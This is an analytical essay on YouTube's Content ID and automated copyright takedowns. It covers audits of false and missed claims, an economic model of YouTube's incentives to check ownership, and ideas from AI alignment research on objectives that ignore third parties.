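Access to Content ID doesn't guarantee protection either. Adalytics, a firm that checks where companies' advertisements appear, found about 9,000 possible copyright violations on YouTube, with more than 250 million views in total. *YouTube pirates are cashing in on Hollywood’s summer blockbusters* (Grant and Mickle, 2025) reports that these included films from every major studio. Over 200,000 people watched a pirated copy of Disney's *Lilo & Stitch* in the days after it opened in cinemas. Uploaders had cropped or altered films to escape detection, and YouTube recommended some of these films on its homepage. Five years earlier, the Copyright Office had doubted that Congress meant the safe harbour to cover software that promotes particular videos.

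YouTube objected that nobody should call the videos illicit without knowing what each rights holder had chosen, since owners often leave copies up. It reviewed 200 of the videos but wouldn't say how many the owners had allowed. It also dismissed the research as an attempt to win customers for Adalytics. Both objections have some merit. Adalytics also did not take a random sample, so its count can't give a rate of missed copies. The count also doesn't show that small owners fare worse, because many of the films belonged to big studios. The research does suggest that small owners might gain less from Content ID than they expect.

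### Why both complaints can be true

Content ID acts only for the copyright owners in its library, so it can make wrong claims on their behalf while doing nothing for anyone else. Making the matching stricter or looser would not change who is in the library.

The cellist who plays Bach could lose both as an uploader and as a rights holder. A publisher with no right to the suite could take the ad income from her video. If a stranger copied her performance onto another channel, Content ID would do nothing, because her recording is not a reference file.

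The complainants disagree about the remedy. Many rights holders want Congress to make filtering a condition of the safe harbour. EFF thinks that would harm more uploaders and entrench YouTube, since few competitors could afford a comparable system. Letting more people use Content ID would also mean more declarations of ownership, which YouTube largely takes on trust. In 2025, the open web form had about 66 times as many users as Content ID.

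YouTube and Google (2022) relied on this danger in their formal answer to Schneider's lawsuit. They said that in the wrong hands Content ID could censor videos that "others have every right to share" and divert income that belongs to other people, which is close to EFF's complaint. Their example was Pirate Monitor, whose false notices they said were apparently a ruse to get access to Content ID. Pirate Monitor had allegedly abused the ordinary takedown process, so keeping it out of Content ID did not prevent the abuse. With Content ID, however, one bad reference file could have done far more damage.

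YouTube also pointed out that agents for Schneider and one of the other plaintiffs had used Content ID to earn money from the works in the lawsuit. Grosse Ruse-Khan thinks most individuals can't realistically afford such an agent, and calls the restricted access to Content ID "selective justice" because courts at least offer everyone the same remedies. If Schneider's account is right, an agent can also license an owner's music without the owner knowing.

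Wider access to Content ID would add errors, but it would also expose some false owners, because their claims would conflict with those of the genuine owners newly admitted. Alternatively, YouTube could give more people access to the Copyright Match Tool, which finds copies but can't claim the income from them. This would address much of Schneider's complaint about searching by hand, but not the wish to be paid.

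The two sides are closest on complete copies. According to TorrentFreak's *U.S. Copyright Office Finds ‘Deep Disagreement’ on Anti-Piracy Measures*, most parties to a later consultation accepted that automated takedowns will always make some mistakes, but disagreed about how many are tolerable. Rights holders argued that fair use is not an issue when somebody shares a whole work. A tool that looked only for whole copies would catch re-uploaded films and albums and spare most critics who quote a few seconds. It would still have to rely on someone's claim about who owns the work. In Schneider's case, the judge thought a jury would have to decide who had licensed her music.

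## The case that the objective leaves out those who are harmed

Content ID can harm uploaders and small owners even when it works as YouTube intends, because it matches videos and applies rights holders' instructions without accounting for who else will be worse off. Economists and researchers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want, say this kind of harm occurs when a machine does what its operator asks but the request is too narrow.

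### The operator's goals and everyone else's

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, distinguish two meanings of "aligned" for AI systems. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator (whoever creates, runs and controls it), regardless of the effects on others. It has social alignment if its goals take into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

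In one of their examples, a developer called Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network and finds that it also increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because the goal he gave the system was narrower than his own. If he learns of the polarisation and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, but social alignment has failed. Inspecting the software won't reveal which failure has occurred, because it is the same in both cases and only Mark's response to the harm differs.

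The two kinds of alignment differ in how they treat externalities, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and whom the beneficiary doesn't compensate. The harm to bystanders who lose a website to address blocking fits this definition well. Uploaders are a harder case because they accepted YouTube's terms and get free hosting and an audience in return, so a defender could call the occasional false claim part of that exchange.

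That defence is weak when the claimant has no rights to the work. The cellist who uploaded her performance of a Bach suite agreed to YouTube's rules, but those rules forbid publishers from registering works in the public domain. The defence is stronger against the critic who plays a label's recording, because anyone who regularly uploads such clips can expect claims.

Social alignment, as Korinek and Balwit describe it, requires an operator to weigh benefits and harms as society would, but not to eliminate every externality. They accept that society has no complete ranking of outcomes. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that no general method of combining people's preferences reliably produces one, short of letting a single person dictate. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ranking, which covers only the choices on which people broadly agree. A system is socially misaligned if it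 contradicts that ranking.

Content ID clearly fails by this standard when it lets a publisher collect income from Bach's composition. People disagree about how much a label should collect from a video that uses a few seconds of its song, so the standard can't settle that case. The charge that Content ID neglects third parties is therefore strongest for false ownership claims and expired copyrights.

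Content ID also has no single operator in Korinek and Balwit's sense, because YouTube and the rights holders share control of it. A false claim can serve the claimant's goals without serving YouTube's. Korinek and Balwit add that an operator may not know about a harm and may have little incentive to find out. They suggest impact assessments for AI systems, modelled on those governments require before someone builds a highway or airport.

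### Why the omitted things run down

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a system must damage what its objective leaves out. In the paper's model, a person (the "principal") cares about L features of the world and always prefers more of each. She gives a machine an objective that includes only J of them (J < L). The machine pushes this objective as high as possible, but the features compete for limited resources, so it can't raise all of them indefinitely.

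Their first result is that if the machine settles in a final state, every unmentioned feature must be at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned feature, and score higher, so the state wouldn't be final.

Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The best possible outcome is 5 of each, a total of 20. If the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue plus engagement quality, because the other two are harder to measure, it ends with about 7.1 of each of those and none of the others. The part they measure rises from 10 to 14.1, but the total falls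 from 20 to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main result is that, under two more conditions, the principal's well-being eventually falls below any given level, whichever features she mentioned and whatever algorithm the machine uses. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of well-being u, the set of feasible states that give the principal at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Second, at least one unmentioned feature must be able to fall very far.

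Content ID fits some of this. Looser matching catches more disguised copies but also more innocent recordings, so rights holders' income trades off against uploaders'. But YouTube stops at a chosen threshold instead of loosening the matching as far as it can, and better technology can reduce both kinds of error. An uploader's lost income is also limited, because a video can't earn less than nothing. The first result is a fair warning, but I don't expect Content ID to cause unlimited losses.

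The more important difference is that the losses in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model are the principal's own. The missing features are things she values, as King Midas valued food when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), an earlier paper on the same idea, measures misalignment against "the true welfare of relevant humans", which leaves open who is relevant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's mathematics still works if society is treated as the principal and the operator's goal as the incomplete objective, but the remedies are harder to transfer.

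Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to make the machine leave unchanged every feature that the objective omits. For Content ID, that would mean catching copies without taking anything from lawful uploaders, which requires knowing which uploaders are lawful. The second is for the principal to keep monitoring the machine and revising the objective so that it always includes whatever currently matters most to her. This works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. If the machine might destroy things for no gain, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

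Revising the objective works because the principal suffers the loss herself, which gives her a reason to make the change. When uploaders bear the loss, YouTube's figures may still look fine, so YouTube needs some other reason to step in.

### What YouTube gains by removing a false claim

Arnórsson and colleagues model that reason, or the lack of one, in an appendix to a draft dated July 2026. They mark the draft as preliminary and ask readers not to cite or circulate it, so the details may change. Less of the project is public. A conference programme of SERCI, a society for economic research on copyright, lists a talk of the same title by Christian Peukert, one of the economists. *Out of Tune*, a public abstract by Bechtold, Arnórsson and Peukert, attributes the imbalances in enforcement mainly to YouTube's access policies but doesn't contain the model.

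In the model, matching is assumed to be accurate, so false claims come only from bad database entries. The assumption is based on the economists' audit, which found that Content ID usually names the right work even when it should make no claim. YouTube chooses how much to spend on checking entries and how many rights holders to admit in order to maximise its own payoff.

Let r be the advertising income from one view of a video that nobody has a right to claim. The uploader's share of r is γ, and a claimant's share is α. D is what a false claim costs YouTube through disputes, compliance work and damage to its reputation. H is the viewers' expected loss, calculated by multiplying the chance that the claim makes the video less available by the harm if it does. The table uses the invented values r = 1, α = γ = 0.55, D = 0.01 and H = 0.05.

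| | No claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader | γr = 0.55 | 0 |
| Claimant | 0 | αr = 0.55 |
| YouTube | (1 − γ)r = 0.45 | (1 − α)r − D = 0.44 |
| Viewers | 0 | −H = −0.05 |

YouTube's gain from removing the claim is the difference between its two entries, D − r(γ − α), or 0.01. Society's gain also includes the uploader's recovered income and the viewers' avoided loss. If the claimant deserves nothing, its lost income doesn't count, and society gains D + H + αr, or 0.61. For each dollar of advertising on wrongly claimed videos, it would be worth spending up to 61 cents to prevent the error, but YouTube would spend only one cent, so it wouldn't make a ten-cent check that would benefit society.

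The two gains differ by H + γr, or 0.60, which is the amount the viewers and the uploader lose. They are third parties in the sense that their losses affect YouTube's payoff only through D. Korinek and Balwit list taxes among the remedies for externalities, and with these numbers a charge of 0.60 per wrongly claimed view would make the two gains equal.

Small changes in the revenue shares can reverse YouTube's incentive to remove false claims. YouTube keeps an estimated 40 to 50% of the revenue from claimed videos, which implies a claimant's share (α) of 0.5 to 0.6. If γ stays at 0.55, YouTube gains 0.06 by removing a false claim when α is 0.6, but loses 0.04 when α is 0.5, because the false claim then earns it more than the lawful video.

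Most of society's gain of 0.61 from removing the claim rests on a moral judgement. When a false claimant takes an uploader's income, the claimant gains the money the uploader loses. Arnórsson and colleagues therefore give the claimant's receipts a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 treats them as an undeserved windfall and 1 counts them like anyone else's income. With a weight of 1, society's gain falls to 0.06. Few people would give full weight to income from a fraudulent claim, but some might be more lenient towards a publisher that forgot an expiry date.

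### When the uploader earns nothing

If the uploader has no right to share in advertising income (γ = 0), YouTube keeps the whole 1 when there is no claim. With a false claim it keeps 0.45 and bears the cost of 0.01, so removing the claim gains it 0.56. Society's gain is still 0.61, so the gap shrinks to the viewers' 0.05. YouTube's incentive to prevent the error is now nearly as large as the social gain, because the claimant's share comes out of YouTube's income.

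The size of the gap therefore depends on who would have been paid. YouTube's interest in preventing false claims is strongest when uploaders have no income to lose, and it weakens as they have more at stake.

In practice, one bad reference file will match videos from both groups, and correcting the file removes all its claims. If half the wrongly claimed views are on videos whose uploaders earn nothing, YouTube's average gain is about 0.29, a little under half of society's. The high figure also depends on YouTube running ads on these videos whether or not anyone claims them. If an unclaimed video would carry no ads, YouTube recovers nothing by removing the claim and gives up its own 0.45, for a net loss of 0.44.

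The same shares also affect small rights holders. When YouTube starts enforcing a valid copyright that it previously missed, its advertising income changes by r(γ − α) per view. With equal shares, the change is zero, but YouTube still has to pay to admit and support the owner. If the uploader earns nothing, YouTube loses 0.55 per view. The arrangement that encourages YouTube to remove false claims therefore also discourages it from enforcing valid ones.

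This part of the model is less secure. Payments to a rights holder are also transfers, so the conclusion that YouTube admits too few owners depends on valid enforcement having some further benefit to society, such as encouraging people to make music. The economists assume this benefit but don't measure it. The model also leaves out the cost to YouTube of lawsuits over copies it missed, although the threat of lawsuits led YouTube to build Content ID. Adding that cost would give YouTube more reason to enforce copyrights, especially those of owners who can afford to sue.

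Small owners can still join through an intermediary, and in the model they do so when their expected income exceeds the fees. Arnórsson and colleagues report that DistroKid, a music distributor, charges $4.95 a year to register a single and keeps 20% of the Content ID income it collects. A song must therefore earn about $6.19 a year before the artist makes any money. TuneCore, a competitor, also keeps 20% but charges no separate fee. At these prices, cost alone probably doesn't exclude many musicians with a moderately popular song, though it could exclude much of a large, rarely heard catalogue.

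### Uploaders who leave and uploaders who complain

The model holds total potential views fixed, so false claims never drive an uploader away. Departures could be included through D, but YouTube keeps 0.45 from an ordinary view in the example, so it would have to lose about 1.3 later views for each wrongly claimed view to raise its gain from 0.01 to 0.61. If the audience watched another YouTube video instead, YouTube would lose nothing.

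There is some evidence that uploaders don't leave. *Staying for Discovery, Monetizing Elsewhere* (2026) found that after advertisers boycotted YouTube in 2017 and the company tightened its rules on advertising income, creators stayed on YouTube, where audiences could find them, and earned money elsewhere. Lindsay Ellis told EFF she does the same. A creator who does this still brings YouTube views. However, the 2017 rule change was general, and a channel that faces repeated false claims might react differently.

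Uploaders can also change what they make. Most of the creators interviewed for *We learn through mistakes* (Dergacheva and Katzenbach, 2023) censored themselves, avoided certain material or adjusted their work before posting it, partly because they feared punishment over copyright. The model's H covers only videos that exist, so it excludes the loss to viewers from videos that nobody made. YouTube also loses advertising income on those videos, but that loss is hard to observe.

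Bad publicity is probably the more realistic pressure. HIIG's *When YouTubers strike back* describes how Channel Awesome, a prominent YouTube studio, publicized copyright claims that had cost it 23 days of income, and how several well-known YouTubers followed with their own stories.

But complaints don't necessarily concern the errors that matter most here. *Copyright at the margins* (Reynolds, Kaye and colleagues, 2026) analysed 149 copyright controversies recorded on Wikitubia, a fan-written wiki about YouTubers, and found that contributors rarely discussed Content ID. This suggests that an ordinary false claim does little damage to YouTube's reputation. It doesn't show that creators are content with the system, since fans may prefer to write about dramatic quarrels.

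A single value of D therefore hides large differences between uploaders. A false claim can become a news story if the channel is famous, but probably won't if the channel is unknown. On this reasoning, the least protected uploaders are those who earn some advertising income but have too few followers to embarrass YouTube.

### What checking would cost

YouTube may also do little checking because checking is expensive. Arnórsson and colleagues needed to know which of several hundred early twentieth-century compositions were still in copyright in the United States. They say that finding out is work for highly paid lawyers and was infeasible for their study, as it would be for YouTube across all its videos.

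The economists found a cheaper approximation by having GPT-5, an OpenAI model with access to web search, classify each composition for less than 50 cents. Its answers usually agreed with two other methods, based on publication dates and copyright notes in a public archive of musical scores. The methods disagreed on only 25 of the 626 compositions that at least two of them could classify. However, the economists had also pointed GPT-5 to that archive, so the agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

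On the invented numbers, a 50-cent check that removes a false claim is worthwhile for society if the claim would otherwise cover at least 82 cents' worth of advertising. YouTube's threshold is $50, or about 89 cents if the uploaders earn nothing. Most checks would find no error, which would raise all these thresholds. If one check in ten found a false claim, society's threshold would be about $8.20 and YouTube's $500. The estimate covers only expiry dates. Finding out who owns a work can require private contracts that a web search won't find.

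The model shows that YouTube could profit from checking too little, but not that profit is its reason for doing so. Limited checking and restricted access would also be expected if, as YouTube says, it finds ownership hard to verify and fears abuse. If income drives its decisions, though, YouTube should take more care over false claims that divert its own money than over those that divert an uploader's. YouTube could test this by comparing how long false claims last on videos whose uploaders do and don't share the advertising income.

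## How often automated claims and notices are wrong

Researchers have measured errors in the automated takedown notices that rights holders send in bulk to Google's search engine and in Content ID claims on YouTube. The main study of the notices covers requests from 2013, so it is now partly out of date. The Content ID audit by Arnórsson and colleagues ran from 2023 to 2025.

### A sample of notices from 2013

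*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) used Lumen, a public archive to which Google and a few other companies send copies of the notices they receive. The archive held 288,675 notices from May to October 2013. One notice can list hundreds of links, so these contained 108,331,663 requests, 99.8% of which went to Google's web search. The researchers drew 1,826 requests at random and, with a team of law students, compared the work named in each request with the page the sender wanted removed.

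In 4.2% of the requests, the page clearly didn't match the work. Careless keyword searches seem to explain many of these. BPI, the British record labels' trade association, was looking for songs by the singer Usher and reported a film called *The House of Usher*. A firm working for the television company HBO was looking for the series *Girls* and reported an episode of *New Girl*. The same firm reported the 280th page of search results for "real estate agent" as infringing HBO's talk show *Real Time with Bill Maher*.

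Counting these mismatches, 28.4% of requests raised some question about their validity. The categories overlap slightly.

| Problem | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Hard to tell which material on the page the sender meant | 10.6% |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% |
| Sender didn't properly identify the work | 4.6% |
| Page clearly didn't match the work | 4.2% |
| Complaint about something other than copyright, such as a trademark | 2.3% |

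Only 4.2% of the requests are plainly mistakes. In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, Madigan and Hartline, who argue the copyright owners' side, point out that a remix or cover isn't automatically fair use. They are right, and a vague link can also lead to a real infringement. The "nearly 30%" in the headlines is therefore the share of requests that a person should have looked at, not an error rate.

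Madigan and Hartline also argue that the links can't have been very hard to find, because Google complied with 97.5% of requests. This argument is weaker because the compliance rate mostly shows that Google's software accepted the notices. *The Rise of the Robo Notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015) reports that Google substantively examined almost none of them. Several smaller services that still read their notices told the researchers that they rejected a far larger share, in some cases over half, though they received different kinds of notices.

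Urban and colleagues estimated that 4.5 million of the 108 million requests targeted the wrong work, and gave a range of 2 to 7 million. That range is wider than it needs to be, because they used the margin of error for a share near 50%. For a share of 4.2%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.042 × 0.958 ÷ 1,826), or about 0.9 percentage points, which gives a range of 3.6 to 5.5 million.

The true figure could also be higher because the reviewers assumed a request was correct when they couldn't examine the targeted material. This happened in 26% of cases, usually because the material was gone. If those requests were wrong as often as the rest, the rate would be about 5.7%.

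It is less clear how much harm the mistakes did. Over two-thirds of the requests targeted torrent sites and search engines for shared files, where wrongly removing a link probably does the public little harm. Some errors harmed nobody. For example, MarkMonitor/DtecNet, a firm that sends notices for large companies, reported more than 57,000 links to file-sharing sites that had already shut down. But these reports suggest that nobody was checking the software's output. Urban and colleagues thought this was because a mistaken takedown has almost no consequences for the sender, who therefore has little reason to prevent it. This is close to the economists' explanation of why YouTube might check too little.

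People who sent notices themselves did no better. In a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, the researchers found that 70.2% were questionable. One person had sent more than half of the requests, all about matters that copyright doesn't cover. Without that person's requests, 36.8% were questionable, which was still higher than the share for automated notices. Automation increases the number of mistakes, but replacing software with untrained people wouldn't eliminate them.

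Seng (2015), in *Copyrighting Copywrongs*, used software to check about three million notices sent to Google for formal errors. At least 5.5% of notices didn't describe the copyrighted work, and at least 9.8% contained no request, named the wrong site or gave a dead link. These are shares of notices, many of which list hundreds of links, so they can't be added to the shares of requests above.

In a 2021 review of the research, Erickson and Kretschmer concluded that accuracy appeared to have improved since Google introduced structured web forms. The 2013 sample supports this only for formal requirements such as signatures and sworn statements, which few requests lacked. A form can reject a notice that has no email address, but it can't check whether the link leads to the right film. Problems in identifying the material were more common in the sample than in a similar study seven years earlier.

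### Five billion requests in 2025

Google Search received 345 million copyright takedown requests in 2014, according to Karaganis and Urban. It processed 3.5 billion in the year to early 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *Google’s Piracy Purge*, and more than five billion in 2025. TorrentFreak breaks down the outcomes of the 2025 requests.

| Google's response | Share of requests in 2025 |
|---|---|
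| Removed the link | About 54% (2.7 billion) |
| Page was not in Google's index | About 35% (1.7 billion) |
| Somebody had already reported the link | 8% |
| Took no action | 3% |

More than a third of the requests therefore concerned pages that Google's search engine couldn't have shown. Van der Sar found that most of the links reported in November 2026 by that month's top sender, Pornhub's parent company Aylo, were also not in the index. These requests aren't necessarily mistakes, because pirate sites keep moving to new addresses and the senders' software sometimes finds or predicts an address before Google does. Google puts the address on a list that keeps it out of future results.

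The 3% is also not an error rate, because it covers only the requests in which Google saw a problem, about 150 million of them. TorrentFreak says senders report Wikipedia entries, *New York Times* articles and government websites every year, but a false request does no damage if Google refuses it. The harmful mistakes are among the requests Google accepted, and finding them would take another hand-checked sample like the one from 2013. TorrentFreak thinks Google is good at protecting sites with an audience and a reputation, which suggests that a false request against an obscure blog is more likely to succeed.

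If the 4.2% error rate from 2013 still applied in 2025, 210 million requests would have been wrong that year, but there is little reason to trust that number. One firm, Link-Busters, sent about 64% of the requests in 2025. It mostly targets shadow libraries (sites offering unauthorised copies of books), and TorrentFreak rates its accuracy highly because it leaves other sites alone. In 2013 it was a minor sender, and among those still reporting links to closed sites. The counts also differ, because Google's totals include repeat requests for the same link, as its *Content removals due to copyright visible changes* explains, whereas the data Google sent to Lumen omitted repeats that led to no action.

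### Testing Content ID with known music

None of these figures describes YouTube, because Google didn't send Lumen the notices it received about YouTube. To test Content ID, Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded 15,740 videos, each with a blank screen and music on the soundtrack. The videos were private, so nobody outside the project could watch them, but Content ID still scanned them. The economists intercepted the data that YouTube's servers sent to their browser, which showed who made each claim, what right they asserted and in which countries. The data also confirmed that the videos without claims had been scanned.

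The first set of uploads contained 4,000 commercial recordings, ranging from obscure tracks to hits. The economists drew them from about 907,000 tracks in Spotify playlists covering 6,201 genres. About 8% came from the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner. Each video contained a 30-second preview of one track. All the recordings were in copyright, so every video should have received a claim if every owner used Content ID and wanted to enforce its rights.

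The second set contained 790 classical recordings that nobody was allowed to claim. The compositions are in the public domain. The recordings may still be in copyright, but their owners released them under Creative Commons licences, which allow anyone to reuse them on certain conditions, and YouTube's rules bar claims on material licensed that way. Nearly half of the recordings came from concerts at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. Others came from the pianist Kimiko Ishizaka, who has released recordings of three of Bach's keyboard works, and from Bernd Krueger, who programs piano pieces in notation software.

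A third set tested whether claims applied only in countries where the work is in copyright. It used pieces by early twentieth-century composers that are still in copyright in Europe but in some cases in the public domain in the United States.

| What the economists uploaded | What should have happened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 commercial recordings | A claim on each, if every owner took part | 2,186 drew a claim (54.7%) |
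| 790 free classical recordings | No claims | 359 drew a claim (45.4%) |
| Pieces free in the US but not in Europe, which drew 641 claims | No claim covering the US | 315 claims covered the US (49.1%) |

In their 2025 public abstract, Bechtold and colleagues reported the first two results as an "under-enforcement rate" and an "over-enforcement rate" of 45% each. The rates match by coincidence, as they measure different mistakes on different music.

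### The right piece but the wrong recording

When Content ID claimed a commercial recording, it named the right song in 97.9% of cases. The economists compared the titles and artists in 2,186 claims with Spotify's, and 1,989 matched. They used an AI model, GPT-5.4, to judge the other 197. It accepted 152, such as those where one title was in English and the other in Japanese, and rejected 45.

Some of the free classical videos drew more than one claim, so there were 417 claims on 359 videos. Of the claims, 386 (92.6%) named the right composition. Arnórsson and colleagues conclude from this that the matching works well and that bad database entries cause most of the trouble.

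This is convincing for the commercial recordings but less so for the classical ones. Of the 417 false claims in this test, 295 (about 71%) were Audio ID claims, which assert that a video contains a particular recording. They consistently named a recording that the video didn't contain. For example, Content ID might identify a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as a different artist's 2010 recording. The economists count this as a correct match because the composition is right, but for the cellist who plays Bach, it would be a matching error.

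The database may also be at fault. If somebody had registered one of the museum's recordings under another performer's name, Content ID would have recognised the sound correctly but reported the wrong artist. The economists couldn't check this because they could see the label on each claim but couldn't listen to the reference file behind it. YouTube has the reference files and could check by playing them.

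The other 122 claims were Melody ID claims, which assert ownership of the composition. These errors clearly come from the database, because nobody owns these compositions. GPT-5.4 judged that in 78 of the 122 claims (64%), the composition and writers listed in the entry didn't match the entry's own title. Content ID had usually found the right tune, but the ownership details attached to it belonged to something else.

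Claimants chose to run ads in 402 of the 417 cases and to block the video in 11. If Ishizaka's fans had used her Bach recordings in public videos with ads, most of those claims would have sent the income to someone else.

Arnórsson and colleagues also cite a much smaller test in Berkowitz's *Algorithmic (In)Tolerance* (2023), which experimented with Beethoven's music on social media and followed 29 copyright claims, none of which survived a dispute. The sample is too small to estimate an error rate, but the result is consistent with the larger audit's finding that classical music attracts claims that the claimant doesn't defend.

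### One name on a fifth of the claims

An entity called LatinAutorPerf appeared on 81 of the 417 claims, or 19.4%. The next most frequent name, Universal's music-publishing arm, appeared on 40. Two accounts that seem connected to LatinAutorPerf appeared only on claims that also named it.

The economists found that claims by LatinAutorPerf and the connected accounts used incorrect composer information. In one case, a piece Joseph Haydn wrote more than 200 years ago was attributed to Béla Bartók, who died in 1945. They conclude that LatinAutorPerf systematically asserts rights in compositions it neither owns nor represents. They call the pattern consistent with "copyfraud", the practice of falsely claiming copyright in works that are free to use. They also cite Reddit complaints from people who received LatinAutorPerf's claims.

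Arnórsson and colleagues don't report a response from LatinAutorPerf, and their evidence can't establish what the company intended. A company that loaded a large catalogue with muddled composer data would produce the same claims as one that was stealing, and the uploader would lose the same income. The Haydn entry could be a sign of carelessness, since a thief would gain nothing by naming the wrong composer unless it helped to get the entry past YouTube's checks. Better evidence would be whether LatinAutorPerf corrects the entry after somebody points out an error or only releases the one claim.

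Bechtold and colleagues wrote in their 2025 abstract that "copyright trolls" drove the 45% rate, but their numbers don't show that LatinAutorPerf alone did. If YouTube had deleted every claim that named LatinAutorPerf, at most 81 of the 359 claimed videos would have become free of claims, and at least 278 of all 790 videos, or 35%, would still have had one. Dozens of other names appear on the list, including Universal's record label on 21 claims and Sony's on six. The economists mostly attributed these labels' claims to mismatched recordings.

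### Claims that cross the wrong border

Shostakovich's First Symphony, published in 1927, is free to use in the United States. His Fifth, published in 1939, is still in copyright there, and both are protected in the European Union until 2045. A publisher can therefore rightly claim the First Symphony in Germany but not in the United States, and Content ID lets it limit its claim to the countries where it holds the rights.

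To test whether publishers do this, the economists had to keep Content ID from matching the recordings, because it checks the melody only when it finds no matching recording. They filtered out the high notes in each video's soundtrack, shifted its pitch and uploaded the video again, up to six times, until Content ID no longer recognised the recording but could still recognise the tune. The fingerprinting was robust enough that 1,368 of the 4,707 recordings still triggered recording claims after the final attempt.

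The final sample had 630 compositions by 22 composers. Of the claims on pieces in the public domain in the United States, 49% covered the United States, compared with 62% of the claims on pieces still protected there. A system that followed the law would show a far bigger gap. Some of the gap reflects differences between composers, since some have more attentive publishers. When the economists compared pieces by the same composer, it shrank to between six and nine percentage points.

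Rights holders seem to choose the countries in which to claim a composer's whole catalogue at once, rather than choosing them for each piece. Content ID then applies that choice to every match. Better fingerprinting would make the problem worse, because Content ID would find more copies of the First Symphony and claim them all in America.

The sample behind the 49% figure includes only compositions that had drawn at least one claim on the melody, so it shows how far existing claims reach, not how often a piece in the public domain in the United States gets claimed there. The 38% of claims that left out the United States when the piece was protected there aren't necessarily errors, because a different publisher may own the American rights.

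### Protected music that Content ID missed

Content ID made no claim on 1,814 of the 4,000 commercial recordings, or 45.4%. Weak detection explains little of this. To show why, the economists estimated how often Content ID would make a correct claim if it could detect every recording in its library:

correct claims ÷ detectable uploads = (share of claims naming the right work × share of uploads claimed) ÷ α

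Here α is the probability that the fingerprinting detects a recording that is in the library. The 2007 Google tests suggest a value between 0.90 and 0.997. Multiplying α by 0.979 × 0.5465 gives between 53.7% and 59.5%. Even at the lowest α, about 40% of detectable uploads would not receive a correct claim.

The main reason is probably that many recordings aren't in the library. Content ID claimed about 90% of major-label recordings but only 51% of independent ones. After adjusting for popularity and country of registration, the figures were about 90% and 58%. Going from the least popular track to the most popular raised an independent recording's chance of a claim by 67 percentage points, compared with about 25 for a major-label recording. The majors seem to register everything, while an independent's music is much more likely to be in the library once it is popular.

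A missing claim isn't always a failure, because the owner may have chosen not to enforce the copyright or never heard of Content ID. The audit can't distinguish these owners from those YouTube turned away or those who couldn't justify a distributor's fees. The 30-second clips may also have lowered the claim rate, because they were about as long as the apparent default minimum for a match. Clip length can't be the whole explanation, since clips of the same length from the major labels' recordings drew claims about 90% of the time, but it could matter for owners who never changed the default.

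The cost to small owners is also hard to judge from the 45%. Most of the missed recordings were probably obscure, and few people put obscure songs in videos, so the share of income that owners lose could be much smaller than the share of recordings that Content ID misses.

Access to Content ID doesn't seem to have widened. The U.S. Copyright Office reported in 2020 that over 9,000 rights holders could use it, and in 2025 the number was 7,626. The three major labels own several of the distributors that register independent musicians' work. Sony owns The Orchard, and Universal bought the parent company of CD Baby in February 2026. This helps explain why the major labels appeared on 36% of the claims in this test, although they had released about 8% of the recordings.

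### Why good matching isn't enough

The 97.9% and the 45% are compatible because they measure different things. The 97.9% is the share of claims that named the right song, so it excludes every recording that received no claim. It also doesn't measure whether anyone had the right to make the claim.

The outcome for an upload also depends on who may register works and what they enter, and a more sensitive fingerprint can't correct either. YouTube might therefore make the biggest difference by checking composers' dates of death, which would catch many of the Melody ID claims on public-domain music, and by requiring a closer match or human review for Audio ID claims on classical pieces with hundreds of recordings. Neither change would help independent musicians whose songs aren't in the library.

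### Why 45% is not the share of claims that are wrong

In the audit, 45% of a particular kind of free recording drew a Content ID claim. This doesn't mean that 45% of Content ID's claims are false, because that share also depends on how much of the music people upload is free, which the audit didn't measure.

Suppose that 3% of music uploads contain only music that nobody may claim. Out of 10,000 uploads, 300 would be free of valid claims and 9,700 would be protected. At the audit's rates, Content ID would claim 136 of the 300 (45.4%) and 5,301 of the 9,700 (54.7%). Of the 5,437 claimed uploads, 136 (2.5%) would have false claims.

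In general, if p is the share of uploads that nobody may claim, f is the rate at which Content ID claims them, and t is the rate at which it claims protected music, then:

share of claims that are false = p × f ÷ (p × f + (1 − p) × t)

| Share of music uploads that nobody may claim | Share of claims that are false |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% |
| 3% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 45.4% |

45% of claims could be false only if half of all the music uploaded to YouTube were free of claimable rights, which seems very unlikely given how many pop songs are on the site.

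The 3% is only an illustration, and the other inputs are uncertain too. People mostly use popular songs in their videos, and Content ID claims those more often. If it claimed 90% of protected uploads, the false share would fall to 1.5%. But some free recordings drew several claims, and counting each one raises the 2.5% to 2.9%. Adding claims that named the wrong song on protected music would bring wrong claims to about 4.5% of uploads with claims. The free recordings in the audit were all classical, where many performances of a piece sound alike, so Content ID might make far fewer false claims on somebody's own rock song.

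All these figures omit two kinds of wrong claim. The economists didn't test fair use, and they didn't check whether the claimant of a commercial recording owned it, because distributors often make claims on an owner's behalf and the names legitimately differ. A claim by a stranger who had registered somebody else's song would have counted as correct. The real share of wrong claims could therefore be well above 2.5%, even if only 3% of music uploads are free.

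Even if only 2.5% of the claims made in 2025 were false, that would be about 63 million false claims. Applying that rate to all claims assumes that claims on films and television are wrong as often as claims on music.

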